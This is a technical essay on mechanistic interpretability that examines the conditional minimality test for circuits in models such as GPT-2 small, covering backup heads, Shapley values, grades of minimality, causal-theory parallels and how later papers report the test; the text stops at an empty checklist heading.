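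The label for any particular edge is less certain. If one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, some ADDER edges will appear in only the larger circuit and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both circuits a similar number of edges. The proportions of the three edge types also depended on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each, while a method that learns which edges to keep found many more ADDER edges. We therefore can't tell from these counts how common substitutes are in GPT-2 small.

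### When K leaves substitutes working

Adding more heads to K helps only if they include v's substitutes.

Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the three Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the model's output. After ablating each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects grew. Doing similar damage was not enough to expose the backups. A backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time when the Name Movers were ablated, but only 40% of the time on average with the matched sets, which is worse than guessing.

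Comparing a head's single and conditional effects was also more informative than the conditional effect alone. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads only by their effects with the Name Movers removed, the figure fell from 94% to 76%, because some heads matter a lot in both conditions. A high conditional score is evidence that v matters, but v is more likely to be a backup if its single-removal score is much lower.

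Even a real increase may come from rescaling rather than substitution. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so ablating K can change how strongly every remaining head affects the output. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling at its normal values, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had therefore made some ordinary heads look more important after the ablation. It could also explain an increase as small as the 0.10 for the Previous Token Heads.

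### When K disables too much

Suppose the three-component circuit gets no credit for doing half the task, so that F is 1 if it does both halves and 0 otherwise. B1's scores change:

| K for testing B1 | Score with half credit | Score without half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 0 |
| {B2} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {A, B2} | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding A to K was harmless when F gave half credit, but now it hides B1's effect because F is already zero before B1 is ablated. Even A, which has no substitute, has a measured effect of zero if K contains both B1 and B2. Whether a K is too large therefore depends partly on F. Accuracy is more likely than logit difference to cause this problem because it counts a nearly correct answer as wrong.

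Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a head's importance depends on the rest of the model. They compared two effects for every head:

- the effect of replacing the head's output in a normal run, which is a single removal
- the effect of restoring the head's normal output in a run on an altered prompt

The second resembles a conditional test in which K contains every component except v. In the second, however, v keeps its normal output, while in the conditional test v computes its output from ablated inputs.

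On the indirect object task, with three unrelated names in the altered prompts, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover 9.9 had a larger effect in the altered run, as expected if other heads compensate for it in the normal run. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 had a larger effect in the normal run. The Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads had almost no effect in the altered run, because they matter only when other heads are active. A very large K would probably make those heads look irrelevant.

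The correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92 when the altered prompts only swapped the names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is limited by how far the altered prompt moves their outputs. The choice of K can therefore seem less important with a mild replacement than with a stronger one.

Models compiled from known programs are also a poor guide to how much K matters. In 99 of the 129 compiled models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input, so a component's effect was the same in both kinds of run. A test that uses a single K could therefore work well in those models and fail in a trained model.

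Performance can also fall below zero. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by roughly 4.7, so ablating the other 118 as well must have raised it by about 1. When K is very large, a change in F may reflect how the remaining heads distort the output after the behaviour has already failed. Reporting F with K ablated, alongside the score, lets readers check for this.

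### Two opposite uses of "redundant"

Some papers call heads "redundant" when their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, the opposite of what ablating substitutes shows. *Gotta Catch them all* labels pairs of heads this way in Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, using prompts that tell it to act sycophantically. Its measure is KL divergence, which is how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values:

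| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 head 3, layer 18 head 5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | Strongly redundant |
| Layer 22 head 9, layer 22 head 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | Synergistic |

The paper describes the heads in the first pair as substitutes for each other, but the second pair behaves more like substitutes.

The confusion may come from the difference between adding components and removing them. If either of two components is enough, adding one to an empty circuit raises F by 1, and adding both also raises it by 1, less than the 2 we get by summing their separate effects. Removing either one from the full circuit leaves F unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1, more than the separate effects' sum of 0. A joint effect smaller than the sum is therefore a sign of substitutes when adding components, but not when removing them.

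KL divergence also makes joint effects harder to interpret because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads push the logits equally far in the same direction and their effects add, ablating both gives about four times the KL divergence of ablating one, or twice the sum of their separate KL divergences. Heads that push in opposite directions can cancel, leaving a joint KL divergence near zero. The six pairs in the paper have joint effects between 0.16 and 1.74 times the sum, so additive effects on the logits could in principle explain all of them. Measuring changes in the logits would be better for finding substitutes for K.

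### Reporting scores for several sets K

A researcher can avoid relying on one K by reporting v's score for several choices of K. A useful minimum would be the score with K empty, the score with the rest of v's class as K, and the highest score found, with the K that produced it. For B1 in the original example, these scores would be 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which show that B1 matters and that something can replace it.

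An average over many sets is another option. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible order of removal:

1. Put all the circuit's components in some order.
2. Ablate them one at a time, without restoring any, and record how much F falls when v is removed.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average.

In a circuit with n components, this is the same as a weighted average over every K:

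φ(v) = Σ_K [|K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] × [F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))]

|K| is the number of components in K. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in K come before v.

In the three-component circuit with half credit, removing A always lowers performance by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Removing B1 lowers performance by 0.5 if B2 is already gone and has no effect otherwise. B2 is removed before B1 in half of the orders, so B1's value is 0.25, and so is B2's. The three values add up to 1, the circuit's full performance. Using Shapley values would also solve the problem of removal order in the nine-head sequence that Wang and colleagues used.

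*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied this calculation to attention heads in multilingual models. An exact calculation requires F for every subset of heads, so researchers usually sample random orders of heads. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) stops following a sampled order once fewer than half of the heads remain. This saves time but leaves out the largest sets K, and a head with many substitutes may show an effect only when it is ablated with one of those sets.

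Averaging only over removals within v's class, with the rest of the circuit left intact, takes fewer measurements. For the Previous Token Heads, this gives 0.92 for head 4.11 and 0.39 for head 2.2, which add up to the 1.31 that the circuit loses when both are ablated. Doing this for all seven classes in the 26-head circuit would take 306 measurements of F. However, the Name Movers and their backups should be treated as one group of 11, which would raise the total to 2,091.

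An average over sets K shouldn't replace the highest score. If ten components can each do a task alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, even though each scores 1 when the other nine are in K. Positive and negative changes can also cancel, so a component that helps with some sets K and does harm with others could average near zero.

Reporting the range of scores shows whether this has happened. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) reports three numbers for each component: the smallest and largest gains from adding it to any combination of the others, and its gain when all the others are absent. They tested every combination of ten heads from the indirect object circuit. Name Mover 9.6 had a negative minimum, so adding it to at least one combination made performance worse. This fits the rise in F that Wang and colleagues saw when they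 ablated 9.6 after the other two Name Movers. If a researcher tests only some combinations, the true range may be wider than the one they find.

These three numbers can be the same for a component that has a substitute and one that doesn't. In the version of the three-component circuit without half credit, A and B1 both have a minimum of 0, a maximum of 1 and a gain of 0 when everything else is absent, even though the circuit can't work without A and B2 can replace B1. Removing each component alone gives different scores, 1 for A and 0 for B1, so a researcher should report the result for an empty K even when using a more elaborate summary.

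## What a pass shows and what it leaves open

If every component of a circuit passes the conditional test, ablating each one changes performance for at least one K, but the circuit can still be much larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues defined four grades of minimality, and the conditional test matches none of them.

### Four grades of minimality

The definitions assume a yes-or-no rule for whether a circuit is faithful, such as staying within a set tolerance of the full model's output. A faithful circuit is:

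- **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful
- **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it unfaithful
- **subset-minimal** if removing any group of components, of any size, makes it unfaithful
- **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components

Each grade implies the ones above it in the list. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, x1 and x2, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

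| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | Always 0 |

The outputs of v2 and v3 cancel, as do those of v4 and v5, so the whole network outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

The circuit {v1} does this alone, so it is cardinally minimal. The circuit {v2, v4} also works, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. This circuit is subset-minimal, since neither component works without the other, but it has one more component than necessary. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal. Removing any one of the three gives wrong answers, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works alone.

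Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but meets no stricter form of minimality. By their own definition this is a mistake, because removing any one of the five components changes the output, which makes the circuit locally minimal. Adding v6 gives a correct example, since removing v1 breaks the larger circuit and removing v6 has no effect.

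Of the 64 possible circuits in this network, 16 are faithful. All 16 are quasi-minimal, eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal.

Stricter grades of minimality take longer to reach. With the paper's search methods, finding a quasi-minimal circuit among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take at most eight faithfulness checks, while finding a locally minimal one could take about 10,000. In experiments on a digit classifier, the quasi-minimal search was the fastest but produced larger circuits than the slower methods.

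### Where the conditional test fits

A locally minimal circuit passes the conditional test with K empty, because removing any single component makes it unfaithful. The only complication is that a removal can cross the faithfulness threshold while barely changing the logit difference. Suppose we call the 26-head circuit faithful if its logit difference is within 0.5 of the full model's 3.56. The gap is already 0.46, so a removal that widened it by 0.05 would make the circuit unfaithful, but the minimality score would be only 0.05, or 1.4% of the full model's logit difference.

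A circuit can pass without being locally minimal, and a pass puts no limit on how oversized the circuit is. The two chains joined by OR pass because K can disable one chain while we test the other. But no single removal breaks the combined circuit, so it isn't even quasi-minimal. With ten parallel chains, every component would still pass with the other nine chains as K, even though nine-tenths of the circuit could be removed.

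The test excludes components that never make a difference. In the XOR network, v6 scores zero for every K, so the six-component circuit fails the conditional test even though it is quasi-minimal.

We can say exactly what a pass means if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. In that case, with F equal to 1 for faithful circuits and 0 for others, v passes exactly when it belongs to at least one subset-minimal circuit inside C:

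1. Suppose v belongs to a subset-minimal circuit S. Let K be everything in C outside S. Ablating K leaves S, which works with v and fails without it, so v passes.
2. Suppose instead that v passes with some K, so C \ K works with v and fails without it. Some subset-minimal circuit lies inside C \ K. It must contain v, because otherwise C \ K would still work after v was removed.

If every component in a circuit passes, the circuit is a union of minimal circuits, but we can't tell from this result how many there are.

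All the heads in the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small pass by the standard that Wang and colleagues used, but the circuit isn't subset-minimal. A version without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads has only 13 heads and comes closer to the full model, so any tolerance loose enough to include the 26-head circuit also includes the smaller one.

### Two components that cancel

Without monotonicity, a component can pass even if it belongs to no minimal circuit at all. The simplest case is the toy model by Niels and Iván in which A does the task alone and the constants −1 and +1 cancel. It gives these values of F:

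| Components left | F |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |

All three components pass when K is empty, yet A alone would do just as well. The circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, like {v1, v2, v3} in the XOR network.

Any number of useless components can pass this way. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two terms cancel, so we can add as many such pairs as we like without changing the output. With 100 pairs, all 201 components would pass, though the one that outputs x is enough on its own.

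Checking faithfulness and completeness as well doesn't solve the problem. Both {A} and {A, −1, +1} are faithful and complete, so the larger circuit meets all three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed. If the two constants were slightly noisy, {A} would be more faithful than the larger circuit.

Niels and Iván argue that researchers should score every subset of the circuit instead of each component individually. For a group V that doesn't overlap with K, the score would be |F(C \ (K ∪ V)) − F(C \ K)|. Removing the group {−1, +1} leaves F at 1 when K is empty and at 0 when K = {A}. The group scores zero in both cases, so it fails, although each member passes alone.

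Backups would still pass this stricter test. In the two chains joined by OR, K can be empty if a group breaks both chains, and K can disable the other chain if the group breaks only one. Scoring groups would therefore detect cancelling components without rejecting backups. A 26-head circuit has too many groups to test them all, but it has only 325 pairs, so testing the pairs would be a practical start.

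### Dividing the model differently

Merging −1 and +1 into one component, which always outputs zero, reverses the result, and only A passes. Niels and Iván point out that this is backwards, because dividing a model more finely should expose more unnecessary parts. Here, splitting an unnecessary part in two makes both halves pass.

Merging substitutes, by contrast, can let them pass with K empty. In the backup example, either B1 or B2 can do half the task, so each scores zero with K empty. If we treat them as a single component, removing it lowers F from 1 to 0.5. Whether a component needs a nonempty K to pass can therefore depend on how the researcher divides the model into components.

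No single way of dividing a transformer is correct, but it is possible to check whether a result survives a coarser division. For GPT-2 small, the published minimality tests include the values of F with whole classes of heads ablated, and the intact circuit scores 2.62 in the same list:

| Class treated as one component | F with the class ablated | Score with K empty |
|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition | 0.24 | 2.38 |
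| Duplicate Token | 0.60 | 2.02 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| Negative Name Mover | 4.07 | 1.45 |
| Previous Token | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Name Mover | 2.11 | 0.51 |

Even the smallest of these scores is 14% of the full model's logit difference, so the heads within each of the six classes don't fully cancel each other out the way −1 and +1 do. The list doesn't give a score for ablating the Backup Name Movers alone. Heads in different classes could still cancel each other out, and the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers push in opposite directions.

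### Why the test lets substitutes in

The test accepts redundant chains by design. Wang and colleagues wanted an explanation to include both chains in their OR example because the model uses both. Completeness requires a circuit to contain its substitute components, but a test for the smallest possible circuit would remove them. The conditional test avoids this conflict by rejecting only components that never matter, so it tests relevance more than size.

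Chen and colleagues sorted edges in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates and showed that reproducing the model's output and achieving completeness require different edges. The smallest circuit that best reproduces the output contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they define completeness by how badly the model does once the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit that scores best on that measure contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate.

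In their example, B1 needs both A1 and A2, B2 needs only one of A3 and A4, and the model adds B1 and B2. The smallest faithful circuit can leave out either A3 or A4, while the smallest circuit whose removal disables the behaviour can leave out either A1 or A2. All four components pass the conditional test. A1 and A2 pass with K empty, A3 passes when K contains A4, and A4 passes when K contains A3. A circuit chosen by this test can therefore serve both purposes, but it won't be the smallest for either.

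Which purpose matters more depends on how the circuit will be used. The 13-head circuit better describes how GPT-2 small normally produces "Mary", but because it omits the backup heads, it is less useful for predicting what happens when someone disables part of the model. Niels and Iván call including the backup heads a design decision that people can argue for or against.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a reason to include redundant components even when finding them takes more work. Some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, so a method that misses redundant components would systematically miss those kinds. This seems plausible, though Mueller doesn't identify any such kind of information.

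None of this justifies passing a cancelling pair. The −1 and +1 components can't substitute for anything, and a circuit is complete without them.

### Causes that count only under a contingency

David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and David Lewis developed this idea into a formal theory in 1973. The single-removal test applies the idea to components and fails in the same cases as the idea itself.

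In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. Either match would have burned down the forest, so the fire doesn't depend on either one alone, though both seem to be causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore let the effect depend on the cause under a contingency. If the second match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the first. In the conditional test, K serves as the contingency.

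Legal scholars have a similar rule, the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test. Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that, under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually occurred and were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Halpern notes the resemblance to J. L. Mackie's 1965 definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

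Mackie's definition closely fits the components of the OR circuit. The first chain is sufficient for the output, but it is unnecessary because the second chain could also produce it. Each component in the first chain is a necessary part of that chain but is not sufficient alone. Ablating the second chain as K leaves the first chain as the sufficient set that the NESS test requires.

This literature also includes a graded alternative to pass or fail. Halpern describes a "degree of responsibility" of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

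For a circuit, N would be the size of the smallest K that gives v a high score. A component with no substitute would get 1, and each of three perfect substitutes would get 1/3. Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions 1/2^N as another option, but either version would reflect how large K has to be, which a bare pass doesn't.

### Substitutes that are idle in the intact model

Allowing contingencies can make a test count something as a cause when it isn't one. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have, which philosophers call preemption. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, yet Billy didn't break the bottle.

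Halpern and Pearl rule out Billy's throw as a cause by allowing only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the effect. To check, we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw but that Billy's rock still doesn't hit an intact bottle, as in the actual case. The bottle then survives. Billy's throw mattered only because the contingency changed what his rock did, so this contingency doesn't count.

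We can run the same check on the backup example, in which B1 normally inhibits B2. B2 passes the conditional test with K = {B1}. But if we ablate B1 and hold B2's output at its normal, inactive value, nothing does that half of the task, so B2 is not a cause of the intact model's output by this definition. B1 is a cause, because ablating B2 doesn't change what B1 was doing. This check distinguishes B1 from B2, but their minimality scores do not.

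The answer again depends on how detailed the model is. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both throws as causes. It excludes Billy's throw only if we add variables for whether each rock hits. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because people who disagree about the cause can then debate which model describes the situation better. For a circuit, the extra variable is the component's output in the intact run, which researchers can record.

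The NESS test has trouble with preemption too. In an example Halpern discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire a cause of the death. The result depends on the definition of "sufficient". According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), a version of the NESS test stated in terms of causal models agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition on all the examples in their paper, including the rock-throwing one.

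Mueller classifies the Backup Name Mover Heads as preemption. In the arsonists' case, both causes act at once, and Mueller knew of no confirmed example of this in a large language model in 2024. Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the preempting component and miss only its backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, or if the researcher measures direct contributions, as Wang and colleagues did to find the Name Movers. If the backup compensates fully, simple ablation misses both components, as it does for B1 and B2.

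Unlike Billy's rock, the real backup heads already contribute something in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that their direct contribution there was about a third of what it was after the Name Movers were removed, so the objection applies at most to the other two thirds.

A similar dispute concerns interventions that change only part of a component's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how they can mislead. One direction in a component's activity may vary between inputs without affecting the model's output, while another could affect the model's output but hardly varies. If a researcher replaces the activity along a mixture of the two, variation in the first direction changes the activity along the second, and a dormant pathway starts to influence the model's output.

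*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing one direction of this kind in an MLP block lowered the logit difference on the indirect object task by 46.7%, while replacing the block's entire output had no comparable effect. The paper treats the drop as an effect that the network doesn't itself produce, but also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful.

The conditional test is less open to this criticism because v computes its own output from whatever remains after K is ablated, without the researcher inserting a signal into it. If v then does the job, the trained network is capable of this, even if ordinary text never requires it.

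A definition of causes for single events also may not be the right standard. Halpern and Pearl designed theirs to judge, after the fact, whether one event caused another. They say that for questions about the future, it is better to ask whether one variable could potentially change another, and that asking this avoids many of the difficulties. The conditional test is closer to this kind of question because it measures what a component can do across many sentences.

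There is also no settled definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports dozens of variations on Pearl's original definition, with no consensus among them, and derives twelve more. The idea that an idle backup isn't a cause is a good reason to label backups separately, but a weak reason to leave them out of a circuit.

Researchers could decide which heads need the label by extending Halpern and Pearl's check to the conditional test. With K ablated, they would measure F three times: with v running normally, with v's output held at its value from the intact circuit, and with v ablated. The drop from the first measurement to the second is what v began to contribute only because K was ablated. The drop from the second to the third is what v was already contributing. The first drop would account for B2's whole score of 0.5 and would be zero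 for B1.

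## How papers report the test and what a report should contain

Later papers give much less detail than Wang and colleagues, who listed a set K and two values of F for every head. *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, the study of sums whose answers are one too high, reports only the scores. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) cites the criterion for circuits in fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* both state that no minimality test was run.

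| Study | Model and task | F | Choice of K | Threshold | Sets K published? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Logit difference | Rest of the class for half the heads, other sets by hand | None set; lowest score about 1% | Yes | All 26 heads have an effect |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B, entity tracking | Accuracy | Ranking in pairs, up to the top 30% of a group | 1% | As a procedure | 72 of 90 heads kept |
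| *Function Induction and Task Generalization* | Gemma-2 9B, off-by-one addition | Logit difference | By hand, no rule given | None set; every score above 2% | No | All 18 heads have an effect |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 small, indirect object | Logit difference | Not stated | Not stated | No | "High" scores |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B and two other models, labelling sentences | Log-probability margin | Test not run | None | None | Effects of groups of heads |
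| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* | Small Particle Transformer, classifying particle jets | AUC | Test not run | None | None | Six heads nearly match the full model |

### Off-by-one addition

A prompt in this task might contain 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then end with 3+3=. Gemma-2 9B often continues the pattern and answers 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* traces this to 18 heads in three groups. Eight "previous token" heads detect that the example answers are higher than expected, six "function induction" heads carry the extra one to the new sum, and four "consolidation" heads seem to finalise the output.

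F is the logit of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the logit of the shifted answer, 7, so a lower value means the model is better at the task. The full model scores 7.17 after ordinary examples and −1.26 after shifted ones. With shifted examples, the circuit alone scores 0.56, which is 78.4% of the way from 7.17 to −1.26. But 0.56 is above zero, so on average the circuit alone gives the ordinary answer a higher logit than the shifted one.

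The appendix uses the original formula for the minimality score and describes the sets K only as "manually constructed". Every head has an effect above 2%. If that percentage is a share of the 8.43-logit range used for the faithfulness figure, 2% is about 0.17 logits, roughly four times the lowest score in the GPT-2 small circuit.

A rule for choosing K would be particularly useful here because heads in the same group do different things. One function induction head raises the logit of the ordinary sum plus one, while another raises the logits of all larger digits. These heads may add to one another's effects more than they substitute for them, so it isn't obvious that K should be the rest of the group.

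The study also searched for missing heads by adding each outside head to the circuit in turn. Six heads each raised faithfulness by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. These gains sum to 13.2 points, but adding all six together raised faithfulness by only about 11, which suggests that their contributions overlap slightly. A seventh head, 36.6, lowered faithfulness by 3.4 points when added alone and by about 7 when added after the other six, so its effect depended heavily on which other heads were present. The minimality scores are for the original 18 heads and could change in the larger circuit.

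### A circuit that changes during fine-tuning

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 indirect object sentences and searched for the circuit again at several stages. They also trained the model on corrupted sentences, such as ones that ended with the wrong name, and then retrained it on correct ones. The model regained its ability to do the task, using much the same mechanisms as before.

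Their appendix states the criterion correctly, with a suitable K for every component. It explains how they chose K for the completeness test, where they removed whole classes of heads, but not how they chose it for the minimality test. They can't have used whole classes unchanged for minimality, because K must leave out the head being tested.

They report that the fine-tuned circuits have higher minimality scores than the original. This comparison is informative only if each score is expressed as a share of its own model's performance. After three passes through the training data, the full model's logit difference was 11.56, more than three times its original value. A head that contributed the same share as before would then have a score more than three times as large if measured in logits.

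They also describe the scores as "identical" in two models that had recovered from different kinds of corruption. Exact agreement would be surprising, since the two circuits' faithfulness differed (95% and 96%). They may have meant that the scores were similar. Publishing K and both values of F would have settled this.

### Ninety heads that read labels

Gao and Gao studied how models learn to label sentences from examples in a prompt. The labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. F is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. When F is 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

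In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads find examples of the same kind as the new sentence and copy their labels. Ablating any one reader worsens the result by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating 20 together worsens it by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers changes it by 0.02. Gao and Gao point out that a head could still count as necessary under the original criterion once others are removed, and write that "we have not run that conditional test".

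These figures don't show that the readers substitute for one another. If each of the 20 contributed 0.037 nats independently, the total effect of ablating them together would be 0.74 nats. In that case, a reader's score would stay near 0.037 for every K, and the conditional test would add little to the single-removal test.

Another experiment suggests that a few readers can't replace the rest. On prompts with rare words as labels, ablating 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made the drop worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information these three lack.

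The case for substitution is stronger for another group, the "brakes", which lower the probability of the most recent label. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 24 brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads individually, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, while 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. At least one of the other 17 is a reader, so the 24 brakes' separate effects add up to at most about 2.2 nats. Without any interaction, they would reach 1.90 only if nearly all of those 17 heads were brakes with effects close to 0.12. The brakes therefore probably compensate for one another, although the interval for their joint effect is wide, from 1.12 to 2.67.

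### Why they describe populations

Gao and Gao argue against looking for one responsible head because no head can write enough of the answer. They prove that a head's direct contribution is limited by how much it attends to the relevant labels and how strongly it writes what it copies. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs direct contributions from at least seven heads.

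Changing the new sentence to the opposite kind can reverse a head's contribution from 0.2 to −0.2 nats, a change of 0.4, so a total change of 1.3 nats needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of such a change and 46 for 80%.

Gao and Gao therefore test groups of heads against random groups of the same size. They also identify the direction in the model's activity that a group reads or writes, and check that it matters more than random directions. This is a reasonable way to describe a function spread over many weak heads. But a large group effect doesn't show that every head in the group is needed, because the group could include a few irrelevant heads without changing the effect much.

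The limit on direct contributions doesn't replace the conditional test either. A minimality score also includes what a head contributes through later heads, which is how the readers pass on much of their information, so a reader's score could exceed 0.2 nats for some K.

A first test, with heads outside the circuit ablated, could set K to the rest of the tested group. This would take only 21 measurements for the 20 readers and 25 for the 24 brakes. Other readers in the circuit could still compensate, so low scores would require testing a larger K.

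### Scores from adding heads one at a time

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger* reports that a true minimality test would require a method like ACDC, an automated search that removes connections whose loss barely changes the output. But ACDC doesn't run the conditional test, because it removes connections one after another and can discard one of two substitutes while keeping the other. For a circuit of six heads, measuring every subset would take only 64 measurements, enough to run the conditional test on each head with every possible set of the others.

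The study instead added the six heads one at a time and measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Each addition gives a minimality score for the head added. Adding the fifth head, L1H3, raised AUC from 0.909 to 0.947 while L1H1 was still missing, so L1H3 scores 0.038 with K = {L1H1}. Adding L1H1 last raised AUC to 0.953, so L1H1 has a single-removal score of 0.006. As with the nine-head sequence in GPT-2 small, a different order could give different scores.

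### How the criterion changes when papers restate it

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers often test minimality by "randomly ablating components" and measuring the change in behaviour. It cites Wang and colleagues, who used random sets to test completeness but chose K deliberately to test minimality. A random K can easily miss a component's substitutes. The review also equates minimality with sparsity, which usually means how small a circuit is.

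Other researchers, including Makou and colleagues, use "minimality" to mean only a circuit's size, which can't show whether any particular edge matters. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, counts the edges. Chen and colleagues replace minimality with sparsity in their list of criteria.

*Criterion C4*, part of a 2026 framework for judging claims about mechanisms, is the single-removal test, which requires performance to fall when any one component is removed and all the others stay intact. Two components that substitute perfectly for each other would both fail this test, as would heads that make performance worse. The framework also requires the smallest sufficient set, a stricter condition.

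The framework's pruning procedure gives a different result from its definition. The procedure removes unnecessary components one at a time, so it keeps only one of two substitutes. Under the framework, the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a sign that there are several minimal circuits, all of which researchers should report. This would preserve the information about backups, but spread it across several circuits. The procedure also mistakenly compares performance after each removal with performance when the whole circuit is ablated, a standard that almost any removal would meet. The intended comparison is presumably with the intact circuit.

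*LAWFUL* (2026) deletes components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. It claims only that no single further component can be removed, not that no smaller combination would work. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* similarly prunes heads in up to five passes and stops when a pass removes nothing.

A third approach removes the whole circuit from the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures the damage with a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing the outputs of all the candidate components. Senthil Kumar ran a similar check with a random control. On a task of continuing repeated text, removing the circuit lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.96. These checks can reveal substitutes outside the circuit, which the conditional test can't. But they don't show that each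 component is needed, because adding an irrelevant component to the circuit wouldn't change the result.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which studies the parts of a model that predict the next token from the current one, gives the most accurate restatement. It calls a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, and a minimal circuit contains only relevant parameters. This definition still differs from the original test because it allows any ablation of the whole model. If v works only with a partner outside the circuit, v counts as relevant under this definition because the partner is present in the whole model. In the original test, the partner is already ablated, so v scores zero for every K.

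The different tests can give opposite results for the same component:

| Procedure | Example | Two perfect substitutes | A component that never matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove v after a chosen K | Wang and colleagues | Both pass | Fails |
| Remove v with everything else intact | *Criterion C4*, as defined | Both fail | Fails |
| Prune until no single component can go | *LAWFUL* | One stays | Removed |
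| Ablate components at random | Rai and colleagues | Depends on the sets drawn | Fails |
| Count the edges | *MechRL* | Not tested | Not tested |
| Remove the whole circuit | *Slaying the Hydra* | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

### A checklist for reporting the test

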